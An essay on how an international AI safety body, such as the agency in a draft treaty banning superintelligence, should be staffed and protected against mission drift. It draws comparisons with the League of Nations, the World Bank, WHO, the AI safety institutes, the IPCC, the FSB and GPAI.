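*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains an unusually detailed plan for a technical secretariat. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The book argues that such AI would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. The drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration. The plan is useful even to readers who reject the ban, because a body with a milder mandate would need many of the same kinds of staff.

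Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with a Conference of all members, an Executive Council of 15 and a Technical Secretariat. The drafters took this structure from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons but left out its limit on how long staff may serve. A Director-General heads the secretariat for a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can appoint or recall one by a two-thirds majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have their own seats on the Council, but they couldn't block a candidate by themselves, because ten votes are enough when all 15 members vote. Any one of the five can block a candidate for UN Secretary-General.

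The secretariat starts with seven divisions, including ones for tracking chips, verifying how owners use them, controlling research and handling incoming information. Under Article III, the Director-General can create and disband divisions without a vote. A Director-General who lost interest in research controls could close that division, and members would have to respond through the budget or a recall. Founders worried about neglect should probably require the Council's consent before a division closes.

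The agency's other duties largely determine how many people it needs. In the table, the last column is an inference from those duties.

| Article | Main duties of the agency | Staff this implies |
|---|---|---|
| IV: training | Review and monitor medium-sized training runs; order pauses | Engineers who can read training code and test models |
| V: existing chips | Check registers every 90 days; observe transfers; oversee destruction | Inspectors and record-keepers who can travel at short notice |
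| VI: new chips | Follow chips from the factory to the data centre; approve sales of manufacturing equipment | Semiconductor and supply-chain specialists |
| VII: use of chips | Verify continuously what declared chips are doing; develop better monitoring tools | On-site inspectors; hardware and security engineers |
| X: suspected violations | Receive intelligence and whistleblowers' reports; inspect suspected sites | Analysts, investigators and people who can protect sources |

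Under Article IV, an agency with too few reviewers would have to let through training runs that nobody had examined, or hold up harmless ones until members lost patience. Members must report a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs) before it starts, and larger runs are illegal. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run can go ahead. The agency may extend the deadline as often as it likes, although members can appeal against excessive delays.

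The agency could also have many sites to monitor. Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep such clusters in facilities that the agency can monitor, and Article VII provides for continuous checks there. Inspectors might use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, or rerun a declared task at the agency's own facility to see whether the operator had told the truth.

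The drafters' notes use nuclear inspection to indicate how large the staff might need to be. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, 500 data centres would need 1,000 inspectors. Cameras and sensors could reduce the number, but the agency would then need engineers to maintain them and interpret the data.

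Under Article X, a majority of the Council can order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the country concerned must grant access within 24 hours. However, both that country and the one that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. An inspector who finds too much may never be approved again. A permanent contract would at least let her keep her job, but the inspected country would still have some influence over who inspects it.

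The draft is surprisingly vague on the question that divided Hankey and Drummond. According to its notes, the staff are expected to be diplomats and technical experts from signatory countries. Article III has no equivalent of the UN rule against taking instructions from governments, and it sets no terms of employment for staff below the Director-General. Members could fill the agency with officials on loan and still comply with the article. Anyone who wants Drummond's kind of secretariat would have to add those rules.

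### Work that a few coordinators cannot do

National institutes could take over some of the ISIA's testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting an international network of these institutes pause dangerous development. But tests of AI models often leave room for judgement, so other countries will want to know who pays the people interpreting the results. The same paper describes model evaluation as an immature science and cites the UK institute's warning that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

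Countries can verify a treaty without an international staff, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they inspected each other's missile sites under arms control treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes starting with a council of the United States and China and supporting each country's own efforts to check on the other. This could work well for two powers with satellites, intelligence agencies and many engineers. Kenya or Norway would have to rely on what those two reported, which is a strong reason for smaller members to want shared inspectors.

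Inspectors will also learn secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that verification methods that are trusted, visible and confidential could help prevent tensions over AI from escalating. Other countries need to be able to believe the inspectors' conclusion without seeing all the evidence behind it. ISIA staff would examine training data under supervision, with a log of who had access, and the agency could share information about a declared training run only if it found a violation. Protecting this information takes secure premises and people to investigate leaks, which an office of ten could hardly provide. An official on loan would also have a second employer, who might want to know what she had seen. Adan and colleagues' fear that wider access could help others build dangerous systems applies here too, since each additional inspector could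 leak information.

Emergencies require a different kind of readiness. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and treats emergency response as a separate model from enforcement. The ISIA would combine the two. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, chip clusters and research. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them.

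The body cannot respond to an emergency until someone notices it. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. An office of ten would need about half its staff for that desk, and the person on duty would still need specialists to call. National institutes could share the night shifts if members trusted each institute to report an accident at a company in its own country.

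### Whose agenda the staff would follow

Critics doubt that an oath can make anyone neutral. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. His government, which was attacking UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld over the organization's operation in the Congo, wanted to replace him with three people. Hammarskjöld conceded at a press conference that everyone has ideals, but said that a person of integrity can still act neutrally. Members can judge officials by what they do. This should be easier with technical work, because a second team can often repeat a test.

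The League's official guidance asked its secretariat not to extend its activities, and to prepare decisions without suggesting what they should be. Hammarskjöld thought such restraint depended on a political authority above the staff that could make decisions. In the Congo, the Security Council gave him a brief, general mandate to help the government, which then split into factions that each claimed to be the government, so anything he did was bound to favour one of them. An AI treaty with numerical limits would leave staff fewer such choices, although the ISIA's emergency powers would still leave some to the Director-General.

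The critics' best example is Joseph Avenol, who succeeded Drummond in 1933. After Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in 1935, Avenol worked behind the scenes against the League's own sanctions on Italy, according to the historian Karen Gram-Skjoldager. In 1940 he sought closer ties with Nazi Germany and the Vichy regime in France. Moraes argues that Avenol had his own idea of what an international order should be, and was not simply the French nationalist he is usually taken for. If Moraes is right, a ban on taking instructions would not have stopped Avenol, because he was acting on his own convictions.

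Defenders point out that after Avenol had dismissed most of the staff, he pressed his Irish deputy, Seán Lester, to resign as well. Lester refused, the few remaining senior officials supported him, and Avenol resigned instead. Officials on loan would probably have asked their own governments for orders. Still, a body shouldn't have to rely on a stubborn deputy, which is a good argument for giving members a power of recall like the one in the ISIA draft.

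The host country can also put pressure on staff, because they live under its laws. In 1952 and 1953 US authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of Americans who worked at the UN. The UN was willing to receive information about its employees, but its Secretary-General held that if he dismissed someone on a government's mere suspicion, or on evidence the government would not show him, he would be taking instructions from it. According to Hammarskjöld, who was not a neutral source, the US government recognised this principle in the procedures it then set up.

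Hammarskjöld admitted that the UN could not investigate job candidates as governments can, and had to ask governments for information about them. An AI agency would face the same problem. If it handled the inner workings of frontier models, it would need much stricter checks, and a country with a good intelligence service could keep out people it disliked by calling them security risks. The UN accepted governments' information but left the final decision to the Secretary-General. An AI agency could do the same, as long as its head could see the evidence and hire a candidate despite a government's objection.

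## The case that mandates, money and reviews matter more than staffing rules

Some people think an international AI safety body's mandate, funding and reviews matter more than who works in its secretariat, which is the focus of both supporters of a small office and supporters of a permanent staff. They argue that member governments and donors cause most mission drift by giving a body new tasks, paying only for the work they like, or ordering it to change course. An official with three years' service will carry out the new instructions as readily as one with thirty. On this view, founders should give the body a narrow purpose that members can't change quietly, find funding that donors can't use to influence its work, and set dates for mandatory reviews of its results.

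Liu's finding that organisations follow their most powerful member into new subjects fits this account fairly well. Principal-agent theory mostly concerns problems caused by the agent, but here the principals change their minds.

### How shareholders and donors change a body's work

Governments planned the World Bank at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944 and own it as shareholders. Rueger's *From Reluctant Champion to Development Ringmaster* describes its original mission as purely economic. Jessica Einhorn, who retired as a managing director of the Bank in 1998, thought it had since taken on far too much. Her 2001 Foreign Affairs article, *The World Bank's Mission Creep*, gave the problem a lasting name. An article archived by Global Policy Forum quotes her complaint that the Bank had replaced an "operational mission" with "an unachievable vision" of conquering poverty. By then its work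 overlapped with that of UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

Shareholders added some of the new work directly. A 1989 US law stops the American director on the Bank's board from voting for a project with significant environmental effects unless an assessment has been available for 120 days. The Bank then needed people to write these assessments. Donors to the International Development Association, the part of the Bank that helps the poorest countries, negotiate new policy commitments when they top up its funds, usually every three years. Many of these additions were sensible on their own, which made them hard to refuse.

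But the Bank's own leaders also played an active part. In *Martin Wolf Vs. the World Bank* (The Globalist, 2004), the economic commentator Martin Wolf blames the Bank's failures mainly on a commitment to lending, almost regardless of what was happening in the borrowing country. He thinks Robert McNamara, its dominant president in the 1970s, made this worse. Governments approved what McNamara proposed, so the history supports a weaker claim than this camp usually makes, namely that the staff could not have widened the mission so far without the shareholders' consent. Einhorn seems to have drawn a similar lesson about who held power. In 2006, according to IDEAs, a network of development economists, she urged the Bank's new president and its major funders to close its main lending arm.

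Donors to the World Health Organization (WHO) influence its work by attaching conditions to their money. WHO can spend its members' compulsory dues, called assessed contributions, on anything in its approved budget. Other contributions are voluntary, and by WHO's own count, donors tied 88 percent of the voluntary money they gave in 2020–21 to purposes they specified.

Assessed contributions covered about 17 percent of WHO's total budget of $6.8 billion for 2024–25, or 23 percent of the base budget, which excludes emergency appeals and some special programmes. For 2026–27, members cut the base budget to $4.2 billion and raised assessed contributions by a fifth, to roughly $1.4 billion, which would be about a third of the base budget if every member paid. But the United States, which had owed 22 percent of assessed contributions, left WHO in January 2026. Unless other members make up the difference,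 the share is closer to a quarter.

Suppose a governing body approves ten programmes at $100 million each and has $300 million to spend freely. Donors pay in full for their five favourites. The other five share the $300 million and run at 60 percent of their planned size. Nobody has voted to change the mission, but the donors have decided which half of it is carried out in full.

WHO already has Drummond's rule on staff loyalty, in Article 37 of its constitution. Article 57 lets it accept gifts only if their conditions are consistent with its objective and policies, much like the clause in WAICO's treaty. Neither article stops a donor from funding only polio work, because fighting polio is consistent with better health. A gift clause keeps out money that conflicts with an organization's purpose, but does little to stop donors from funding only the part of that purpose they prefer.

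### What governments did to the AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes are a more recent example, though most are national offices, which a minister can redirect far more easily than dozens of governments can redirect a treaty body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes how the British, American and Japanese institutes started out with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI, no power to regulate, and no general responsibility for AI policy. They mainly tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

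Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change", but the same press release announced a new team at the institute to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, including its use to make child sexual abuse images. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that he had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

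The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, saw a turn towards defence and national security. Ian Hogarth, the renamed institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. His account fits the 2024 baseline better, since weapons and cyberattacks were already at the centre of the tests. Dropping bias probably changed little too, because Araujo and colleagues recorded that critics were already accusing the first institutes of neglecting it. The new name therefore described much of the old work, and the main addition was ordinary crime. In his letter, Kyle also kept the study of risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, a purpose that the word "security" might have excluded.

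The American institute's purpose changed more. At President Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But Lutnick also told it to assess how the United States was doing in international AI competition and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

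Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The stated purpose had changed, as Carvao said, but the statement was right about the testing, which was still going on in mid-2026, according to two people consulted for Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

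Two government actions in 2026 did more damage, and neither required a new statement of purpose. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. Internal testing continued, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times), but outsiders could no longer see the results.

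Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page opens with the 2025 wording, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

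In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would leave the US centre for the White House. By November the centre had no permanent head, and the White House had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre still issues some guidance, and NIST is taking comments on one draft until February 2027. The centre's regular budget is $10 million a year, the same as Araujo and colleagues gave for 2024–25, although Transformer also reports a two-year loan of another $10 million. The British institute has several times as much.

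A new name is therefore a poor guide to drift. Anyone who watched only for name changes would have worried about Britain in 2025 and might have missed the June order to the Americans. Presidents and ministers gave the orders in both countries, which supports the view that drift starts with governments. The American case also shows a limit to that view, because a rule protecting the director from dismissal would have helped in April.

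The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed by agreement among its members. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) committed them to research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting results, and including countries at all levels of development. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement describes a new focus and doesn't attribute the idea to any one government.

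After "safety" disappeared from the title, the practical work was close to the testing part of the original plan. Members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first best-practice guidance for outside organisations that evaluate AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. This is useful for safety, but also for companies that want to sell more reliable products, and the December announcement put considerable weight on trust and adoption. In the founding statement, members had promised a common understanding of risks and of ways to reduce them. If they keep improving measurement but stop asking what the results imply for safety, they will neglect that part of the mission even though their reports look as rigorous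 as before.

### Clauses that make drift harder

The simplest protection is a narrow written purpose, which gives any member grounds to object when a proposal falls outside it. The World Bank's founding articles require that its loans "except in special circumstances, be for the purpose of specific projects". In 1980, the Bank used that exception to begin lending to governments in return for broad changes in economic policy. An AI body's founders could require a separate vote each time somebody invokes an exception, and have each permission expire after a year.

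An amendment rule determines who can change a body's purpose and how many must agree. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of members must support holding a conference to consider an amendment. A majority of all members must then vote for it, with none against, and every government that voted for it must ratify it. One member can therefore protect the original purpose by voting against a change, but it can also block an improvement that every other member wants.

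The American centre had no such protection, and a press statement set out its 2025 purpose. A House committee has since advanced a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer argues that this would help insulate it from political influence. A future president could then not abolish the centre without Congress, but could still leave the director's post empty or keep the findings secret unless the law also addressed those matters.

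Review conferences make members examine the whole body at fixed intervals. Without them, members might look only at next year's budget. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a review conference roughly every five years, and Article VIII says these reviews must "take into account any relevant scientific and technological developments". The clause guarantees only that members meet, and at both the 2018 and 2023 conferences they failed to agree on a final document. A review would be harder to waste if members had to vote on a short list of questions, such as whether spending still matched the body's purpose.

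An expiry date goes further by closing the body unless members renew it. Article 27 of the regulation that founded ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, established it from 14 March 2004 "for a period of five years". The EU extended this period three times, then made the agency permanent in 2019 and gave it a larger role in certifying products. The clause didn't prevent ENISA from growing, but legislators had to approve its continuation openly each time. For an AI safety body, the voting rule for renewal matters as much as the date. If renewal needs consensus, a single government could close the body just by waiting. It would be safer to let a majority renew it, or to let only the newer programmes expire while the core inspection work continues.

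Assessed contributions are meant to stop donors from choosing the work, because the money is not tied to a project. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly divides the organisation's expenses among the members, and under Article 19 a country that owes two full years' worth normally loses its vote there. But the penalty is slow, and a large contributor can do a lot of harm by paying late, or by leaving, as the United States left WHO. Founders could limit the damage by capping any one country's share and keeping a reserve. They could also require that a fixed part of every voluntary gift go to the core budget, so that a donor who wants a training centre also has to pay for some testing.

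Outside evaluation gives members an account of the secretariat's work that the secretariat didn't write itself. The statute of the UN's Joint Inspection Unit gives its inspectors "the broadest powers of investigation" into the efficiency of services and the proper use of funds, though they can only recommend changes, not order them. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit the access of the independent firms that vet their safety practices, or stop using them. An executive head who picked the secretariat's evaluators could do the same, so the governing body should appoint them and publish their reports.

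### When the technology outgrows the purpose

These clauses work by making change slow and visible, but slowness is a serious drawback in AI. Even a treaty with a faster route for technical changes can take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members update its lists of chemicals without a full amendment. A change is approved if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Members added that family of chemicals to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Chemistry hardly changed in that time, but an AI body that took as long to recognise a new kind of system might find that developers had already replaced it.

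AI agents show how a narrow mandate can become outdated. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers also need to examine the steps along the way, where the agent may have made a huge mistake. If the institutes' founders had defined their job in 2023 as checking the answers that models give, that definition would now be obsolete. The network's mission statement referred to "advanced AI systems" and did not prescribe a method, so its members could take up agents without rewriting it. They plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance.

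How the founders define the subject therefore matters a great deal. A limit expressed in computing power, like the ones in the superintelligence treaty, gives inspectors something to measure, but it grows weaker as developers learn to do more with the same chips. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* instead measures advanced AI against the strongest existing systems, so the definition moves with the technology. Under that definition, last year's model drops out of the mandate when a better one appears, even if the older model is still dangerous and by then far more widely available. A careful drafter would cover any system that has ever met the definition.

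Velasco also proposed that the summits, whose agenda had widened with each new host, adopt a written framework covering several years. Organisers would update it regularly but "not change [it] substantially in most years". A treaty body could similarly combine stability with revision by dividing its rules into three layers. The treaty would state the harms to prevent and be very hard to amend. An annex would hold the definitions and thresholds, which a two-thirds vote could change within weeks. The technical staff would choose the testing methods.

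This arrangement probably deals with most of the problem of obsolescence, but it makes drift possible again. Members who can't add a new purpose to the treaty may try to slip it into the annex as a definition. The word "security" was broad enough for a British minister to add fraud to the work of an institute that had concentrated on far graver dangers. Founders could require anyone proposing a change to an annex to identify which harm in the treaty it addresses, and let a minority of members send doubtful changes to the slower procedure. They could also make urgent changes temporary, as the superintelligence draft does.

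No clause will stop governments that all want the same change, and perhaps none should, since the mission belongs to them. The clauses are more useful when one powerful member or donor wants something the others wouldn't openly accept. Even then, somebody has to notice that a definition is out of date or that a favoured programme is crowding out the rest, and explain the problem to busy delegates. Much of that work will fall to the secretariat, so even with the right mandate and funding, it will need staff who understand the technology and can safely tell members what they don't want to hear.

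## Does a small secretariat drift less?

Several international bodies have worked for decades with offices of fewer than 40 people, and one has no office. If small secretariats drift less, the effect should be visible in these bodies. Costs are in Swiss francs (CHF).

| Body and purpose | Staff | Yearly cost | What the office does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC): assesses climate research | 17 (March 2026) | CHF 3.2m, out of a total budget of CHF 12.1m (2026) | Organises sessions, books travel, runs the online review of drafts, raises money |
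| Antarctic Treaty: reserves the continent for peace and science | 10 (2026) | Almost constant since 2011 | Supports the yearly meeting and provides continuity between hosts |
| Wassenaar Arrangement: coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with military uses | An office in Vienna with its own head | – | Supports the members' meetings and the work on lists of controlled goods |
| Basel Committee: sets standards for regulating banks | Supplied by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | Supported by the BIS | Supports the committee's groups, keeps records, deals with non-members |
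| Financial Stability Board (FSB): coordinates financial regulators | 37.6 (March 2026) | CHF 15.2m (2025–26) | Supports the plenary, four standing committees and six regional groups |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG): sets rules for nuclear exports | None | No general budget | Japan's mission in Vienna circulates papers and keeps the record |

The climate panel's staff count comes from the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). Its budget comes from a paper that the secretariat gave member governments (IPCC, 2025). They approved the 2026 figures that October, according to a draft record of the meeting (IPCC, 2026). The FSB publishes audited accounts (FSB, 2026). The Antarctic office's staff count comes from CSIS's *Governing Antarctica in 2026* (2026). The Antarctic Treaty Secretariat reports that it has added only one post since 2006–07, although its tasks have grown.

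### Who does the rest of the work

None of these offices could do its organisation's main job alone. More than 660 scientists from 90 countries will write the climate panel's next three main reports, according to Eco-Business' *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*. They are volunteers, and each gives hundreds of hours, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. If the average is 400 hours, they will contribute 264,000 hours, or 165 years of full-time work at 1,600 hours a year. That is equivalent to about 41 people working full time for four years, more than twice the number in the secretariat.

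Governments also support separate technical units that help the authors. The World Meteorological Organization pays the panel's Secretary, and the UN Environment Programme pays the Deputy Secretary. The secretariat's own staff spend much of their time on logistics. For one authors' meeting in Paris in December 2025, they arranged travel and visa support for 251 people. Registering a new traveller in the payments system takes about two weeks. Between October and March, they also prepared, negotiated or concluded 39 legal agreements.

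The Basel Committee and the FSB both rely on their members' officials. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists people from the European Central Bank and the Bank of Mexico as leaders of the group that monitors risks to the world's banks. The committee's new Secretary General, Ben Gully, was a senior Canadian bank supervisor and had already co-chaired one of its groups (Basel Committee, 2026). Most of the FSB's staff also come from its member institutions. The BIS, a bank that serves central banks, pays 98 percent of the FSB's recorded costs and provides free offices, computers and personnel services. With 662 staff members of its own, according to its *Annual Report*, the BIS is large enough to provide this support. The FSB's headcount therefore understates the resources needed to run it.

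Export controls work in a similar way. The Wassenaar Arrangement has an Experts Group that deals with the lists of controlled items, and its secretariat employs a specialist to support that work. In March 2026 it advertised the post on a two-year, extendable contract, open only to nationals of participating states (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has no such secretariat. Its *Is the NSG a Formal Intergovernmental Organisation?* explains that governments share the organisational work voluntarily. The chair rotates, and since 2013 a technical experts group has advised on keeping the control lists up to date, according to the NSG's *Organisation*. The Antarctic Treaty's members hold their meeting in a different country every year, and Japan hosted it in 2026.

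An AI safety body could borrow labour in all these ways, but some of it would be harder to get. Climate scientists can assess published research from their own universities, but the most important facts about an unreleased AI model are held inside the company that built it, where a volunteer professor can't look them up. Bank supervisors are a closer comparison because they have legal powers to demand information in their own countries. National AI institutes would need similar powers before an international office could depend on them to the same extent.

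### Whether these bodies kept to their purpose

The NSG offers the cleanest test because it has no staff whose ambitions could cause drift. Its 48 participating governments make rules meant to keep nuclear trade peaceful (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Suppliers founded the group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the members exempted India from the rule that importers must accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor given up its weapons. The members made this exception openly and by consensus, so it was not drift in the strict sense, but the absence of a secretariat did not protect the original rule.

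The Antarctic Treaty also changed most before it had a secretariat. It took effect in 1961, its members added a major agreement on environmental protection in 1991, and the secretariat opened in Buenos Aires in 2004. The later record is more encouraging for supporters of a small office, because the staff took on more tasks without much more money or many more colleagues. A separate commission in Hobart, Australia, handles the related subjects of marine protected areas and krill fishing, so the treaty meeting doesn't need a fisheries department. The founders of an AI body could likewise agree in advance which organisation will handle training, development aid and commercial standards.

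The FSB shows that a small office can take on a wide range of subjects. The G20 leaders created it in April 2009, when Bitcoin was three months old. In March, the FSB (2026) reported that its work in 2025 had covered crypto-assets, cross-border payments and the ability of financial firms to keep operating through disruptions. The same announcement described a review of why countries had slowed down in carrying out G20 reforms. An office of 38 can add subjects with little extra work if central banks and ministries supply the experts. The FSB's mandate is to address weaknesses in the financial system, and crypto-assets plausibly qualify, so the range of its work reflects a broad mandate more than drift. It still undermines the argument that a small staff will have no spare time for new projects, because that argument holds only if the staff have to do the projects themselves.

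The climate panel has kept to the same subject since 1988, but its finances show how easily members can neglect a small body. In 2025 its trust fund received CHF 3.8 million and spent CHF 6.9 million, according to the IPCC (2026) secretariat's paper on fundraising. If contributions stay at that level and spending goes ahead as planned, the money will run out by the end of 2028, before the current round of reports is complete. The panel's Deputy Secretary, Ermira Fida, said that by June 2026 it had received only 19 percent of that year's approved budget, according to PINA.

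To save money, the secretariat has frozen a vacant junior post. Much deeper cuts would keep the fund solvent, but they would move every meeting online from 2027 and leave the new reports untranslated. Members have also failed to agree on a timetable at four sessions in a row, the fourth in October 2025, and authors complained that they couldn't plan their research or teaching. None of these problems comes from an overambitious secretariat. A larger office would have cost more and might have run out of money sooner, though it would also have had more people to look for donors.

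These six cases are too few and too different to prove much, and they leave out little-remembered small bodies that collapsed. Still, they suggest that keeping a secretariat small limits what its staff can start but has little effect on what members start or stop.

### What the statistical studies measured

Researchers have tested related ideas on larger samples, but none of the four best-known studies that bear on secretariats directly measured fidelity to purpose. One measured staff growth, one performance, one whether organisations were still active, and one survival. Survival, performance and fidelity to purpose are different outcomes. An agency founded to test AI models might do excellent tests for five years and then close, while another might last for fifty years by giving up testing and running popular training courses.

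In *Staff Growth in International Organizations* (2007), the economists Roland Vaubel, Axel Dreher and Uğurlu Soylu compared staff numbers between organisations and over time, using data on up to 27 organisations from 1950 to 2001. They found that staff numbers rose more than in proportion to membership, so an organisation with 100 staff that doubled its membership would typically end up with more than 200. They attribute this to the principal-agent problem. When there are more members, each pays a smaller share and has less reason to check whether the staff are necessary.

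Staff numbers may also grow for more innocent reasons. New members bring new languages and new problems, and the number of pairs of members that could disagree grows much faster than the number of members. Statistical controls can only partly separate these causes from weak supervision. Even if every extra post was wasteful, that wouldn't show drift, since an overstaffed testing agency may still spend all its time on testing. The study gives founders a reason to make members vote on new posts, but it doesn't show whether doing so would protect the mission.

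*Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, examines the performance of 53 organisations. It combines donor governments' official evaluations with a survey of the organisations' staff about how much freedom they had in practice. Organisations with more practical freedom from governments performed better. Formal rules granting independence didn't reliably produce that freedom, which depended more on alliances with groups such as NGOs and on how technical the work was. In Lall's account, the main threat to performance is governments using an organisation for narrow national interests, and misbehaving officials are a lesser threat.

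This is the strongest statistical evidence against tight control by governments, and it applies especially well to technical work such as AI testing. But the data compare organisations at roughly one point in time, so some may have gained their freedom by performing well. Donors graded the organisations and may have favoured those that did what donors liked. The evidence also concerns freedom rather than size, and a staff of fifteen respected engineers may have more freedom than a thousand clerks.

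Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) comes closer to measuring neglect. Gray sorted international economic organisations, many of them regional trade bodies, by whether they were still functioning. About 52 percent were alive, about 10 percent were essentially dead, and the remaining 38 percent were "zombies", which still held meetings and employed people but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations were more likely to stay alive if they could attract capable staff, which depended partly on how much freedom staff had and whether people wanted to live where the headquarters was.

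For an AI body, the quality of the staff may therefore matter more than the number. But the causation could run the other way, because talented people avoid organisations that are already failing. A secretariat can also be very active and still have drifted, if it is doing work its founders never intended. Trade blocs are an imperfect guide to a safety body. When a trade bloc stops working, its members can usually go on trading, but if an AI inspectorate stops working, people may wrongly believe that somebody is checking the models.

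In *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra followed about 150 organisations, some dating from the nineteenth century, and estimated how various features affected an organisation's chance of dying in a given year. Organisations with larger secretariats were less likely to die. Debre and Dijkstra reason that a large staff can respond to a crisis by adapting the organisation and finding support for it.

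Governments probably also give more staff to organisations they value, which would have survived longer anyway. A bigger problem for supporters of a large office is that critics blame drift on the same abilities that help an organisation survive. Staff who can find new tasks when the old ones lose support may save the organisation by changing its purpose. Debre and Dijkstra's result is compatible with large secretariats drifting more, less or about as much as small ones.

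Liu's job postings show which subjects organisations hire people to work on, so they come closer to measuring whether an organisation keeps to its founding purpose. A direct test would estimate how much of each organisation's spending went to that purpose after ten and twenty years, and compare small secretariats with large ones that do similar work. It would also have to count the labour that members lend.

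### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is the closest thing to a trial of a small secretariat in AI. Canada and France proposed it in 2018 as an international scientific panel modelled on the IPCC. By its launch in June 2020, it had become a partnership meant to connect AI research with practical use. It had 15 founding members, including the European Union and the United States, which had at first held back from joining.

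The founders divided the work among several bodies. A small secretariat within the OECD in Paris served a council of ministers and a steering committee. Two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris, supported outside experts, who worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The Canadian and French sides paid for their own centres, and Japan later added a third in Tokyo. Governments took turns as chair. This design was close to what supporters of a light body recommend.

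By 2024 GPAI had 29 members. That July, at a meeting in New Delhi, they agreed to combine it with the OECD's own work on AI. The new partnership kept the GPAI name and brought together 44 countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The two groups of experts also merged.

Size explains some of this. The central office was small and the centres were funded separately, so it had little capacity to turn experts' projects into something ministers would use, and little power to resist a merger. But the staff didn't pull GPAI away from its purpose, and hiring a few more would not have solved the main problem, which was that another organisation in the same building was doing similar work.

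Funding probably mattered more. The centres depended on their host governments, so members had no large common budget to allocate to the projects that deserved to grow. When a few governments fund separate parts of a body, each can protect its own part, and none has much reason to strengthen the central secretariat. Even with more money, GPAI would have had to explain why the same countries were paying for two groups of AI experts.

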